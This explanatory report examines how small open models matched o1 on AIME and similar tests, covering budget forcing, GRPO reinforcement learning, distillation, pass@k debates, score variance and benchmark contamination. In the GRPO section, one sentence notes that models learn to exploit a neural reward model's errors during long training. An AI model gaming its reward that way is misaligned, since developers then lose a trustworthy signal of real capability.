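A model trained on a fourth set, the 1,000 questions with the longest chains, scored 59.6 on GPQA Diamond, slightly above the s1K model, but did worse on the mathematics tests, so choosing training examples for length alone is not enough. Training on the full pool took 394 processor-hours and produced about the same results as s1K. On AIME, the team's 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from 13 points below s1K to 20 above, so the test can't show which is better. The advantage of s1K over random selection is four AIME problems, from one training run per set. This result supports careful selection but doesn't show which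 of the team's criteria matters most.

### Forcing a model to stop or continue

s1 writes a special marker when it finishes thinking and begins its answer. Budget forcing uses this marker to control the length of the chain. To shorten a chain, the program inserts the marker once the model has used a set number of tokens, optionally followed by "Final Answer:", and the model has to answer with whatever it has worked out. To lengthen a chain, the program blocks the marker when the model is about to write it and adds "Wait" instead. The model then continues from its own text with that word at the end.

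In the paper's example, s1 counts the letter r in "raspberry", gets 2 and is about to stop. The program then inserts "Wait", and s1 rereads the question, counts again and gets 3. The program would have inserted the word even if the first answer had been right.

Muennighoff and colleagues judged methods of controlling length on three measures. Control is the share of test runs in which the chain stays within the set limits. Performance is the highest score a method reaches. Scaling is the average slope between every pair of runs,

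Scaling = average of (f(b) − f(a)) / (b − a), over all pairs with b > a

where a and b are the numbers of thinking tokens in two runs and f is the score. A positive value means that longer chains went with higher scores.

Budget forcing scored 100 per cent on control because the program determines when thinking ends. Stating a token limit in the prompt scored 40 per cent because the model couldn't reliably count its tokens, even after being trained to. When the prompt limited the number of steps instead, the model wrote fewer but longer steps and used about as many tokens as before.

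The team also tried sampling complete answers until one fit within a token limit. Accuracy fell as the limit rose. The team thinks this is because s1's short chains tend to be the ones that start on the right track, while the long ones contain mistakes and backtracking. Getting a chain under 3,500 tokens took an average of 655 attempts.

According to the paper's abstract, s1 beats o1-preview on competition mathematics by up to 27 per cent. This is a relative difference. On AIME 2024, s1 scored 56.7 per cent and o1-preview scored 44.6 per cent, a gap of 12 percentage points, or between three and four of the thirty problems. s1 solved 15 problems without forcing and 17 with it, so more than half of its lead comes from two extra problems, which could be luck.

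A week later the team released s1.1, the version trained on R1's chains instead of Gemini's. This table gives both models' AIME scores in per cent after different numbers of forced continuations.

| Times "Wait" was added | s1, 2024 | s1, 2025 | s1.1, 2024 | s1.1, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 26.7 | 56.7 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 53.3 | 30.0 | 56.7 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 53.3 | 33.3 | 56.7 | 50.0 |
| 4 | 56.7 | 36.7 | | |

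s1 gained three problems on the 2025 exam as well, which makes it less likely that the improvement on the 2024 exam was pure chance. But s1.1 gained nothing on either exam, and without any forcing it equalled or beat the best forced score of s1. Better chains to learn from raised the 2025 score by 23 points, and forcing raised it by 10 at most. The gain from forcing may have come from making up for s1's habit of stopping too early, which s1.1 seems to have had less of.

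The choice of word made little difference. When forced to continue twice, s1 solved one extra AIME 2024 problem with "Wait" and no extra problems with "Hmm", "Alternatively" or no word at all. On GPQA Diamond, s1's reported score rose from 56.6 to 59.6 with forcing, but this gain is uncertain. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a doctoral thesis by one of s1's two lead authors, lists the model with its unforced AIME and MATH-500 scores but gives 59.6 for GPQA Diamond. That figure may be a copying error, or it may be the unforced score, in which case forcing added nothing on GPQA Diamond.

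Forcing also stopped raising the AIME score when the team blocked the marker six times, and blocking it too often sent the model into loops. The context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle, sets another limit. When the team prompted s1 to use up to 512 steps, 12 of the 30 AIME responses exceeded the window and the score dropped sharply. A search over 16 chains at once, with a second model scoring the partial solutions, improved results more than longer single chains did.

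Another of the team's experiments shows most clearly that length alone is not enough. The team trained one version of the model on examples cut off at 4,096 tokens, which removed the end of 74 per cent of them, so few showed a chain of reasoning reaching its answer. This version averaged 20,721 thinking tokens per AIME problem and scored 30.0 per cent, while the version trained on complete examples averaged 6,984 tokens and scored 50.0 per cent.

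### Where the rising curve comes from

The s1 paper plots accuracy against thinking tokens, and the curve rises much like the one OpenAI published for o1. In July 2025, Wu, an independent researcher, argued in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* that most of this rise comes from cutting the model's reasoning short. If a model normally needs 7,000 tokens, limiting it to 500 makes it guess. Raising the limit step by step to 8,000 then restores its normal score, which looks like a gain from extra thinking.

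Wu tested this on AIME 2024 by shortening the responses of s1 and three other models that still answered when told to stop reasoning. All four produced the rising curve, including Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model s1 was built on. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had no training on long chains of reasoning and scored poorly even without a limit. A rising curve is therefore weak evidence that a model can use extra thinking to exceed its normal performance.

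The ordinary Qwen models began to get problems wrong once the output limit was about 100 tokens below what they normally needed, while s1 could still answer some problems correctly with a third of its usual output. This is because long reasoning chains often reach the answer early and then check it or solve the problem again.

When Wu then added "Wait" repeatedly, s1's score rose with the fourth "Wait" and fell with the fifth, as the model kept changing its answer to the same problem. For four other models, Wu added "Wait" twice per run and averaged up to three runs. The first three columns of figures are AIME 2024 scores, and the last is the share of answers that stayed the same after the first "Wait", all in per cent.

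| Model | First answer | After one "Wait" | After two | Answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 85.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 13.3 | 14.4 | 15.6 | 85.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 15.6 | 16.7 | 18.9 | 70.0 |
| DeepSeek's 32B student | 77.8 | 77.8 | 77.8 | 98.9 |

The reasoning model in the table gained nothing. After the second "Wait", more than half of its responses repeated the previous one word for word, sometimes after an opening such as "Let's re-check this". Making the models choose tokens more randomly reduced the repetition but lowered most of their scores.

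Wu added "Wait" to these four models' finished responses and sent back the whole conversation, whereas the s1 team's budget forcing interrupts the reasoning before the model states an answer. A model may be less likely to revise an answer it has already stated. But s1.1 didn't improve on AIME either when the s1 team applied budget forcing to it.

Wu's shortening experiments are also some of the best evidence that long chains matter. They keep the model and problems the same and change only the length, so we can attribute a drop in score to the missing steps. We can't do that when comparing R1 with GPT-4o. A reasoning model needs much of the chain it normally writes, but adding "Wait" is a poor way to improve its score further, partly because the program adds the word whether or not the answer is wrong.

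### When extra length pays

*Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) supports this distinction. It describes how accuracy first rises as the chain gets longer, then falls as the output becomes repetitive. It also cites Zeng and colleagues, who compared long and short solutions in 2025 and found that models lengthen their chains mainly by revising what they have already written, and that the number of "Waits" grows in proportion to length. A model that keeps revising can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

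How a model was trained affects whether it benefits from more thinking time. *Budget Internalization* (2026) examines a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters, trained by rewarding correct answers within a limit of about 4,000 thinking tokens. One experiment discarded the model's final answer, removed the end marker, added "Wait" and let it continue. The model used more tokens, but its accuracy did not start rising with length again.

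Models that wrote more did not always score higher in *MathArena* (2025), an evaluation on recent mathematics contests. R1 averaged 11,038 tokens per problem across the contests and DeepSeek's 1.5B student averaged 20,106, but in one of the rankings R1 scored 41.7 per cent and the student 11.7. DeepSeek's updated R1 of May 2025 averaged 23,855 tokens, about twice as many as the original, and scored 76.7. DeepSeek had trained it further, so its chains were probably better as well as longer.

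OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b allows a fairer comparison, because the same weights can run at low, medium or high reasoning effort. At each setting, Hariri and colleagues collected 80 answers to each of 186 problems from contests held in 2025 and 2026. A second model scored every answer without seeing the correct answer, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring one for each problem. The results, in per cent of problems, were as follows.

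| Effort | At least one of 80 answers correct | Selected answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 72.6 | 58.1 |
| Medium | 91.9 | 75.8 |
| High | 93.6 | 81.7 |

An imperfect method of choosing among 80 high-effort answers solved more problems than a perfect method could have solved with 80 low-effort answers. The high-effort answers are much longer, so the comparison does not hold compute equal, and the results for medium and high effort are too close to rank with confidence. But the gain from low to high effort is far larger than any gain from "Wait", and it comes from a model that OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to work at different lengths. At high effort, 16 per cent of the responses reached the limit of 81,920 tokens, while none did at low effort.

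## Can a small model reach the same scores by its own reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on its own attempts at problems with checkable answers. Unlike distillation, it does not need a stronger model whose reasoning the developer can read. By March 2025, a 32-billion-parameter model trained this way had matched R1 on competition mathematics. But the small models that did best had first learned from worked solutions, usually generated by a stronger model. When DeepSeek skipped that step, a model of the same size scored only 47.0 per cent on AIME 2024, slightly above o1-preview.

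### Learning from a group of attempts

DeepSeek trained R1 with an algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). For each problem the model writes a group of answers, 16 in R1's case, and a program gives each one a reward, for example 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The program then compares each answer with the rest of its group by calculating an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

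Suppose a model writes eight answers to a problem and gets two right. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.43, about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.43, about −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token in the two correct answers and lowers the probability of every token in the six wrong ones, in proportion to these advantages. The slightly changed model then writes the next group of answers to another problem.

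If only one of the eight answers had been correct, its advantage would have been 2.65, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly than a common one. If all eight are wrong or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

GRPO also limits how much any one group of answers can change the model. It caps the benefit of making a token much more probable than it was when the model wrote the answer, and it penalizes the model for moving away from an earlier copy of itself.

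The advantage applies to the whole answer, so if a correct answer contains a wrong step, training reinforces that step too. But the model also trains on its own text, mistakes included, and is rewarded for recovering from them, unlike a student model that copies a teacher.

DeepSeek based the rewards on the same automatic checks of answers and code that it used to filter its student models' training examples, and added a separate reward for the right layout. It did not use a neural network to score the reasoning, because models learn to exploit such a network's errors in long training runs.

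R1-Zero is the best evidence that this method can produce long reasoning without a teacher. DeepSeek trained it from the base version of V3 by reinforcement learning alone. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model's AIME 2024 score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent over 10,400 steps, with 32 problems per step. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward did not favor length, and at one point it suddenly began to write "wait" much more often. But R1-Zero has 671 billion parameters, and its base model could already solve about one AIME problem in six.

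### QwQ

Alibaba's Qwen team released QwQ-32B-Preview on 27 November 2024, eleven weeks after o1-preview. The announcement, quoted by Willison (2024), says the model's understanding "blossoms like a flower opening to the sun" when it has time to think. It did not explain the training, and ETCentric's *Qwen with Questions* (2024) notes that no research paper came with it. The model beat o1-preview on AIME 2024 and roughly equalled o1-mini on MATH-500, with 90.6 per cent. Nobody outside Alibaba could tell whether it had reached these scores through reinforcement learning, by copying another model, or both.

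Qwen was more open about the finished model, QwQ-32B, which it released on 5 March 2025. Its announcement describes two stages of reinforcement learning. The first covered only mathematics and programming. A program checked the final answers in mathematics, a server ran the code on test cases, and scores in both subjects kept rising during training. The second stage was much shorter and covered general abilities such as following instructions and using tools. Its rewards came partly from fixed rules and partly from a reward model, a network trained to score responses. Qwen found that the second stage improved these abilities without much loss in mathematics or programming.

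In March 2025, Qwen claimed that QwQ-32B performed comparably to R1, a model with twenty times as many parameters. QwQ-32B scored 79.5 on AIME 2024 and 63.4 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 79.8 and 65.9 for R1 and 63.6 and 53.8 for o1-mini. Its AIME score was also slightly above both of o1's published figures, the higher of which was 79.2. Compressed versions appeared almost at once. Willison (2025) lists files from 17.2 to 34.8 GB, the smallest of which fits on a 24 GB graphics card.

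Qwen credits reinforcement learning for the result, but the training started from a "cold-start checkpoint". For R1, the cold start meant fine-tuning on thousands of long worked solutions before reinforcement learning began. Qwen did not say what QwQ-32B's cold start consisted of or which model, if any, wrote the data for it. It also did not say how many problems, training steps or processor-hours it used. QwQ-32B therefore shows that a 32B model trained with reinforcement learning can reach 79.5, but it is unclear how much of that score came from the reinforcement learning.

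### When copying wins, and when practice does

DeepSeek tested reinforcement learning without a cold start on the base version of Qwen2.5-32B, the same model from which it made its distilled 32B student. The model trained by reinforcement learning scored 47.0 on AIME 2024, and the distilled student scored 72.6. *Scale or Reason?* (2025), a study that compares distillation with using a larger model, gives their averages over DeepSeek's tests as 58.45 for reinforcement learning and 71.55 for distillation. DeepSeek concluded that developers of small models should distill from a strong model if they can.

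Other comparisons support this, though the size of the advantage varies a lot. *Scale or Reason?* reports that Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model averaged 58.91 after reinforcement learning and 60.71 after distillation. Hu and colleagues distilled a model from only 920 of R1's responses, and it scored 61.2 on AIME 2024, while DeepSeek had reached 47.0 by training the same base model with reinforcement learning. Their distilled model also wrote many more words such as "wait" than a model trained from that base by reinforcement learning alone.

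GRPO's formula helps explain why a weak model gains so little from practice. If a model solves a problem in 1 per cent of its attempts, a group of 16 answers contains a correct one only 15 per cent of the time. The other 85 per cent of groups contain only wrong answers, so the model learns nothing from them, though they take just as much compute to generate. At a success rate of 30 per cent, almost every group contains both correct and wrong answers. Distillation gives a weak model complete solutions to problems it can't yet solve, so that it can then get enough answers right to learn from practice.

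In February 2025, Luo, Tan and colleagues at Berkeley combined the two methods in DeepScaleR, applying reinforcement learning to the smallest of DeepSeek's distilled models, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The training used about 40,000 competition problems and needed only their final answers, not worked solutions. The team reported that the model's AIME 2024 score rose from 28.8 to 43.1 per cent and its MATH-500 score from 82.8 to 87.8 per cent.

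Most of the cost of such training goes into generating answers. Luo and colleagues estimated that repeating DeepSeek's procedure with long answers from the start would take at least 70,000 processor-hours on Nvidia A100s, even for a model this small. Instead, they kept answers short at first, then raised the limit to about 16,000 tokens after 1,040 steps and 24,000 after 1,520. The run took 3,800 processor-hours and cost about $4,500, ten times as much as the final training run for Sky-T1.

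The team advertised DeepScaleR as better than o1-preview. On AIME 2024, that claim depends on which o1-preview score is used. DeepScaleR's 43.1 is above the 40.0 in the team's table and the 42.0 that OpenAI published in December 2024, but below OpenAI's original 44.6. On MATH-500, DeepScaleR beats every published score for o1-preview. Either way, a model that takes up about 3 GB at full precision came within one problem of o1-preview on a hard exam, five months after o1-preview's release.

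So copying a good teacher's chains of thought is the better start for a small model when the developer has access to them. Reinforcement learning is useful once the model can solve a fair share of the problems, and it is the obvious choice when no better teacher is available. The strongest small models use both methods, so the dispute is mostly about which one accounts for their scores.

### VibeThinker

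Sina Weibo, the company behind the Chinese social network Weibo, has taken this combination furthest in very small models. In November 2025, *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues) presented the company's VibeThinker-1.5B, which scored 80.3 on AIME 2024 and 74.4 on AIME 2025, compared with 79.8 and 70.0 for the original R1. The team put the total cost of training at $7,800.

The model first learned from worked solutions, and the team saved copies of it at intervals during training. The team divided mathematics into algebra, geometry, calculus and statistics, and for each field picked the copy most likely to solve a problem at least once in several attempts. It then averaged the parameters of the four chosen copies, rather than keeping the single copy with the highest score. The team reasoned that reinforcement learning can only strengthen approaches the model sometimes tries, so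 a model with more varied approaches has more to gain.

For the reinforcement learning, the team changed GRPO to favour problems that the model solves about half the time. It multiplies each advantage by a weight

w = exp(−γD)

where D measures how far the group's success rate is from one half and γ sets how much that matters. If γ is 1, a group with four correct answers out of eight has a weight of 1. With two correct answers the weight is 0.88, and with one it is 0.73. This tempers the strong push that GRPO gives to rare successes, which are more likely to be lucky guesses.

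VibeThinker-3B followed in June 2026. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VibeThinker-3B*, describe a longer sequence of training, starting from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for programming:

1. The model learned from several solutions to each problem, written by "strong teacher models" that the report does not identify. It then trained further on hard problems only. These were ones that VibeThinker-1.5B had got wrong in at least six of eight attempts and whose solutions ran to 5,000 tokens or more.
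2. It practised by reinforcement learning on mathematics, then on programming, then on science.
3. The team collected correct solutions from the versions saved after each of these subjects and used them to train a single model by imitation.
4. A last round of reinforcement learning covered following instructions.

During the mathematics training, the team added a phase that rewarded shorter solutions. It changed only the rewards of correct answers, by up to 0.2. If a group contains two correct answers, of 5,000 and 10,000 tokens, their rewards become 1.2 and 0.8. The average stays at 1, so a short wrong answer never gets a higher reward than a correct one.

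The team also tried a short length limit at the start of reinforcement learning, which had helped DeepScaleR and VibeThinker-1.5B. This harmed the 3B model, and later training with a longer limit could not fully repair the damage. The team suspects that its better starting data had already removed the rambling, so the short limit cut off only useful reasoning. It therefore set the limit at about 64,000 tokens throughout reinforcement learning. The best schedule for the length limit may depend on what the model learned beforehand.

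The table compares the results with those of other open-weight models, in per cent. LiveCodeBench v6 is a later edition of the programming test.

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 91.4 | 94.3 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 79.8 | 84.0 | 62.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 20 billion | 91.7 | 90.2 | 61.0 |
| R1, May 2025 version | 671 billion | 87.5 | | 68.7 |
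| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 93.1 | 94.2 | 80.8 |

Weibo's own team tested VibeThinker-3B, averaging 64 attempts per problem on AIME and 8 on LiveCodeBench. The team took the other models' scores from their developers' reports and public leaderboards, so test conditions may differ, and the 0.1-point lead over DeepSeek V3.2 is too small to be meaningful. The 10-point lead over Qwen3.5-4B on AIME 2026 amounts to three of the thirty problems. The 18-point lead on LiveCodeBench is harder to explain by differences in test conditions.

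The team also reports 97.1 on AIME 2026 with a method that uses far more computation. The model writes 32 solutions to each problem, picks out five important claims from each and tries to refute them. A solution whose claims all survive counts as a full vote for its final answer. If only four of the five survive, it counts for 0.8⁵, or about a third of a vote. Like cons@64 scores, this score is not comparable to single-attempt scores.

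Neither VibeThinker model shows that a tiny model can reach these scores by reinforcement learning alone. The score of 94.3 came from the whole training sequence, including the teacher models' solutions. The 1.5B model's base had scored 6.7 per cent on AIME 2024, so most groups of its answers would have contained no correct answer to reward.

### New ability, or the same ability more often?

Weibo's team assumes that reinforcement learning strengthens what a model can already do now and then. This idea has a stronger form, which is that it does nothing else. The main evidence comes from pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt,

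pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem in 1 per cent of its attempts has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (its pass@256), even though the problem adds almost nothing to its ordinary score.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, giving each model many attempts per problem. The mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion, and other models were tested on programming and on questions about images. With a single attempt, the trained models scored higher in every test. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then scored higher. On one set of mathematics and science problems, the 32B base model solved about 9 per cent more than its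 trained version with 128 attempts each.

Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30 per cent of its attempts and problem B in 1 per cent. After training, it solves A 90 per cent of the time and never solves B. Its average pass@1 over the two problems has risen from 15.5 to 45 per cent, but its average pass@256 has fallen from 96 to 50 per cent. Yue and colleagues saw this pattern in one of their training runs, where pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 steadily fell.

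Yue and colleagues checked whether the base model was reaching the right answers by luck, which is more likely with many attempts. They read its solutions to the AIME problems it solved in under 5 per cent of its attempts. Leaving out one unclear case, they found at least one sound chain of reasoning for five of six problems. Guessing is nearly impossible in programming, where a solution has to pass a whole set of tests, and the curves crossed there too.

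The paper also tested whether the trained model's solutions were new to the base model. They had low perplexity under the base model, which means it could easily have written them. This test covered only two AIME problems, with 16 solutions to each, so it is weaker evidence than the pass@k curves.

Distillation, by contrast, enabled DeepSeek's 7B student to solve more problems than its base model at every number of attempts, so copying R1 had taught it to solve problems the base model couldn't. This fits the gap in DeepSeek's comparison between 47.0 with reinforcement learning and 72.6 with distillation.

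Which account is right makes little difference to the scores that small models matched. AIME scores measure accuracy on single attempts, and a user without an answer key can't pick the one correct solution out of 256. Raising a model's success rate on a problem from 1% to 90% is therefore a large practical gain, even if the model learns nothing new. The dispute matters more for how much reinforcement learning can ultimately improve a small model. If it only makes solutions that the base model can already produce more likely, the limit depends on the model's pretraining and on the teachers it has copied.

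### Would longer training change the result?

Yue and colleagues left open whether longer training could take a model beyond its base model's abilities. Nvidia researchers soon argued in ProRL (2025) that it could. They trained DeepSeek's 1.5B student for over 2,000 steps on a broad mix of tasks. A penalty kept the model close to an earlier copy of itself, and they periodically replaced that copy with a newer one. They reported that the trained model solved some tasks that the starting model had failed no matter how many attempts it made.

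*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) suggests why longer runs give mixed results. Models mainly improve on problems that are already easy for them. When the researchers trained a model only on hard problems and extended the run from 512 to 2,048 steps, it solved more and more of the problems that its base model could not. But it also forgot how to solve others, and its overall pass@128 fell. Longer training is therefore not enough unless the developer also prevents this forgetting.

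*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found the same exchange under standard training. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it failed a larger number that the base model had solved, so the gains don't show in the total. Some of the gains may be luck. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts will fail it 256 times in a row 60 per cent of the time, and may well solve it in the next 256 without having learned anything. This objection applies less to the study's other experiment, in which training only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests.

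Other developers have seen no gain. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning runs, reports that a base model solved 20 of 30 problems when given 64 attempts at each, and its trained version solved 19. The trained version solved none of the ten problems that the base model had failed. The developers therefore cancelled a planned longer run, but they had not tried anything like Nvidia's procedure.

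The gains are clearest on tasks that barely appear in the pretraining data. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved none of a family of programming puzzles in 128 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning in stages, it solved all 100 test puzzles. The first stage gave credit for partly working solutions, to avoid groups in which every answer gets the same reward. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) is a controlled study with artificial problems. The pretrained model almost never solved the hardest ones, even with 1,024 attempts, but after reinforcement learning it solved them reliably within 16.

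Luck can't explain a jump from none to all, so these results rule out the claim that reinforcement learning can never add an ability. They are weaker evidence about AIME, since pretraining text is full of competition mathematics, and the evidence on AIME itself is mixed. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that a 7B base model overtook its trained version on AIME 2024 as the number of attempts grew, while a 32B base model never did. On logic puzzles, both trained models pulled ahead of their base models. The paper adds the caveat that pass@k depends heavily on how randomly the model chooses its tokens. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a different training objective let a 4B model solve three AIME 2025 problems that neither its base nor a GRPO-trained version had solved. Three problems are not many,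 but the model could also solve every problem that the other two could.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) selected 20 problems that a model solved rarely or not at all in 256 attempts and had a teacher write structured solutions to them. They fine-tuned the model on these solutions, continued with GRPO, and repeated the whole procedure twice more. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this raised the average pass@256 on AIME and MATH-500 by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5.

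## How much of the match is ability, and how much is the test?

Most claims that a small model matched o1-preview or o1 rest on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. These problems had been online for months when Alibaba released Qwen2.5, the base of most of these models, in September 2024. A match can look better than it is because 30 problems give an imprecise score, or because the model may have seen them in training. These two problems can't explain the large leads over o1-preview, but they could explain several of the narrow ones.

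### The error on a 30-problem exam

Suppose the 30 problems are a random draw from a large pool of similar ones, and a model would solve half of the pool. If it tries each problem on the exam once, the standard error of its score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) = 0.091

or about 9 points. In 95 per cent of such exams the score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, which is about 18 points either way. The same model could score 33 one year and 67 the next.

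Averaging over many attempts, as DeepSeek does with 64, removes only part of this error. If p is the model's success rate on a particular problem and k is the number of attempts at each, then

variance of the score = (variance of p across problems + average of p(1 − p) / k) / 30

The term containing k measures luck within the attempts, and it shrinks as k grows. The other term comes from which problems happened to be on the exam, and more attempts don't reduce it. If a model solves half of the pool 90 per cent of the time and the other half 10 per cent of the time, its standard error is 9.1 points with one attempt per problem and still 7.3 points with 64.

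Giving two models the same exam cancels some of the remaining error, because a hard exam is hard for both. Suppose the gap between their success rates varies from problem to problem with a standard deviation of 30 points. The average gap then has a standard error of 30/√30, or 5.5 points, so a lead has to be about 11 points, or more than three problems, before we can rule out chance. DeepSeek's 32B student beat o1-preview on AIME 2024 by far more than that, 28 points. It finished 1.8 points below o1's lower published score, which is almost no evidence of which model is better. QwQ-32B and R1 scored 0.3 points apart, but the true difference could likewise be 10 points in either direction.

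Scores are more precise on tests with more questions. The standard error is 1.3 points for a score of 90 on MATH-500 and 3.5 points for a score of 60 on GPQA Diamond.

Published error margins often cover only the random variation between a model's attempts at the same problems. *MathArena* gives OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b an average of 80.4 ± 3.4 over four contests with 130 problems in total. This margin treats the model's four answers to each problem as independent, although a model that fails a problem once will often fail it again. A margin for predicting the model's average on other contests of this kind could be up to twice as wide.

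### Running the small models again

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., April 2025) measured how much scores depend on details that developers seldom report. It tested nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and the 40 problems of AMC 2023, an easier contest. It kept the hardware and software fixed and varied one setting at a time.

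The first setting was the random seed, the number that determines a run's random choices. Over 20 runs, changing only the seed moved AIME 2024 scores by up to 15 points. The team describes this as a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, but the 15 is more likely the gap between a model's best and worst runs, because independent attempts at 30 problems cannot have a true standard deviation above 9.1. In the team's final results, standard deviations on this exam were mostly between 3 and 7 points. The team recommends averaging at least ten runs.

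Temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, also moved scores by up to 15 points. Higher temperatures tended to give better but less stable scores. A related setting that excludes improbable tokens moved scores by up to 8 points. DeepSeek tested its students at a temperature of 0.6 and the s1 team tested its model at 0, so part of the gap between their scores may come from this difference.

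A model's score also varied across five computer clusters, by up to 8 points for one 1.5B model and 6 for DeepSeek's 7B student. Some of that variation is chance too. If each cluster's score is an average of ten runs, chance alone would produce a gap of 4 or 5 points between the highest and lowest of the five.

DeepSeek's 1.5B student scored 26.6 with both of two evaluation programs, while the 7B version of s1.1 scored 22.2 with one and 17.7 with the other. That gap is larger than the 1 to 2 points Hariri and colleagues call typical, but it comes from only three runs. Models did best when the prompt asked for mathematics and used the chat layout they had been trained on. Low limits on output length also lowered scores. The team reasonably concludes that a score reflects the whole system, including the prompt, sampling settings and stopping rule, and not just the weights.

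Hochlehnert and colleagues then tested a larger set of models under one procedure, using the best settings for each. They averaged ten runs on each AIME exam and three on MATH-500. The table gives percentage scores for DeepSeek's two smallest student models and some of the models that other developers made from them by reinforcement learning.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
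| DeepSeek's 1.5B student | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS3 (from the 1.5B) | 29.7 | 24.7 | 84.2 |
| II-Thought (from the 1.5B) | 32.0 | 24.0 | 86.6 |
| STILL-3 (from the 1.5B) | 34.7 | 24.0 | 86.6 |
| FastCuRL (from the 1.5B) | 36.3 | 27.0 | 87.9 |
| DeepScaleR (from the 1.5B) | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| DeepSeek's 7B student | 52.3 | 39.0 | 94.1 |
| Light-R1 (from the 7B) | 53.0 | 41.0 | 93.5 |

The team concluded that most of the reinforcement learning had produced no meaningful improvement. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 per cent, but the retest found no statistically significant gain. DeepScaleR was the only model with clear gains across the tests. It gained about 8 points on each AIME exam, which is more than three standard errors if we count only chance variation within attempts. By the same calculation, FastCuRL's gain of 4.7 points on AIME 2025 is a little over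 two standard errors, so the two models differ less clearly than the team suggests.

DeepScaleR improved mostly in reliability. In a separate comparison on AIME 2024, it beat its starting model by 9.0 points with one attempt per problem, but by only 0.2 points when one correct answer in ten attempts was enough. That fits Yue and colleagues' pass@k results.

DeepScaleR scored 37.0 on AIME 2024 in the retest, down from the 43.1 its developers reported, which drops it below every published score for o1-preview. Its MATH-500 score was 87.8, matching the developers' figure. The retest came closer to DeepSeek's own AIME scores, within a point for the 1.5B student and within about three for the 7B student. The 7B student still scored higher than o1-preview.

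The results were more worrying when reinforcement learning was applied directly to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that scored 20.7 on AIME 2024 and 8.7 on AIME 2025. Two trained versions, Oat-Zero and LIMR, reached 28.0 and 30.7 on the 2024 exam but only 8.8 and 7.8 on the 2025 exam. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this as overfitting and consider supervised fine-tuning more dependable. The 7B version of s1.1, for example, gained more on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one. But DeepScaleR gained equally on both, so reinforcement learning does not always cause this problem. Another possible explanation is Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pretraining data.

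### Problems the models had already seen

Contamination means a model's training data included the test problems or close variants of them. The two halves of AIME 2025 took place on 6 and 12 February 2025, according to the benchmark notes in *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents. DeepSeek had released R1 and the smaller models distilled from it on 20 January, so none of them can have trained on the published exam. R1's score fell from 79.8 on the 2024 exam to 70.0 on the 2025 exam, and s1's score without budget forcing fell from 50.0 to 26.7.

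Such drops do not prove contamination, since the 2025 exam may have been harder. *MathArena* corrects for this by working out which scores in the two years earned the same rank among human contestants, then checking whether each model's pair of scores fits. Many models did 10 to 20 per cent better on AIME 2024 than their 2025 results implied. QwQ-32B-Preview did about 40 per cent better, which the paper calls extreme contamination. If that means 40 percentage points, nearly all of its score of 50.0 is in doubt. The discrepancy was much smaller for HMMT, a harder contest run by Harvard and MIT students that is less likely to be in training data.

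OpenAI's scores may be inflated as well. The company released o1-preview seven months after AIME 2024, and MathArena's researchers think most leading models are contaminated with that exam. Contamination undermines a match only to the extent that it helped the small model more than OpenAI's.

A new exam can also contain problems similar to ones already online. A search found matches for 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems and one of the 30 HMMT problems. Most were easier problems, and MathArena's researchers don't think they affected the overall results.

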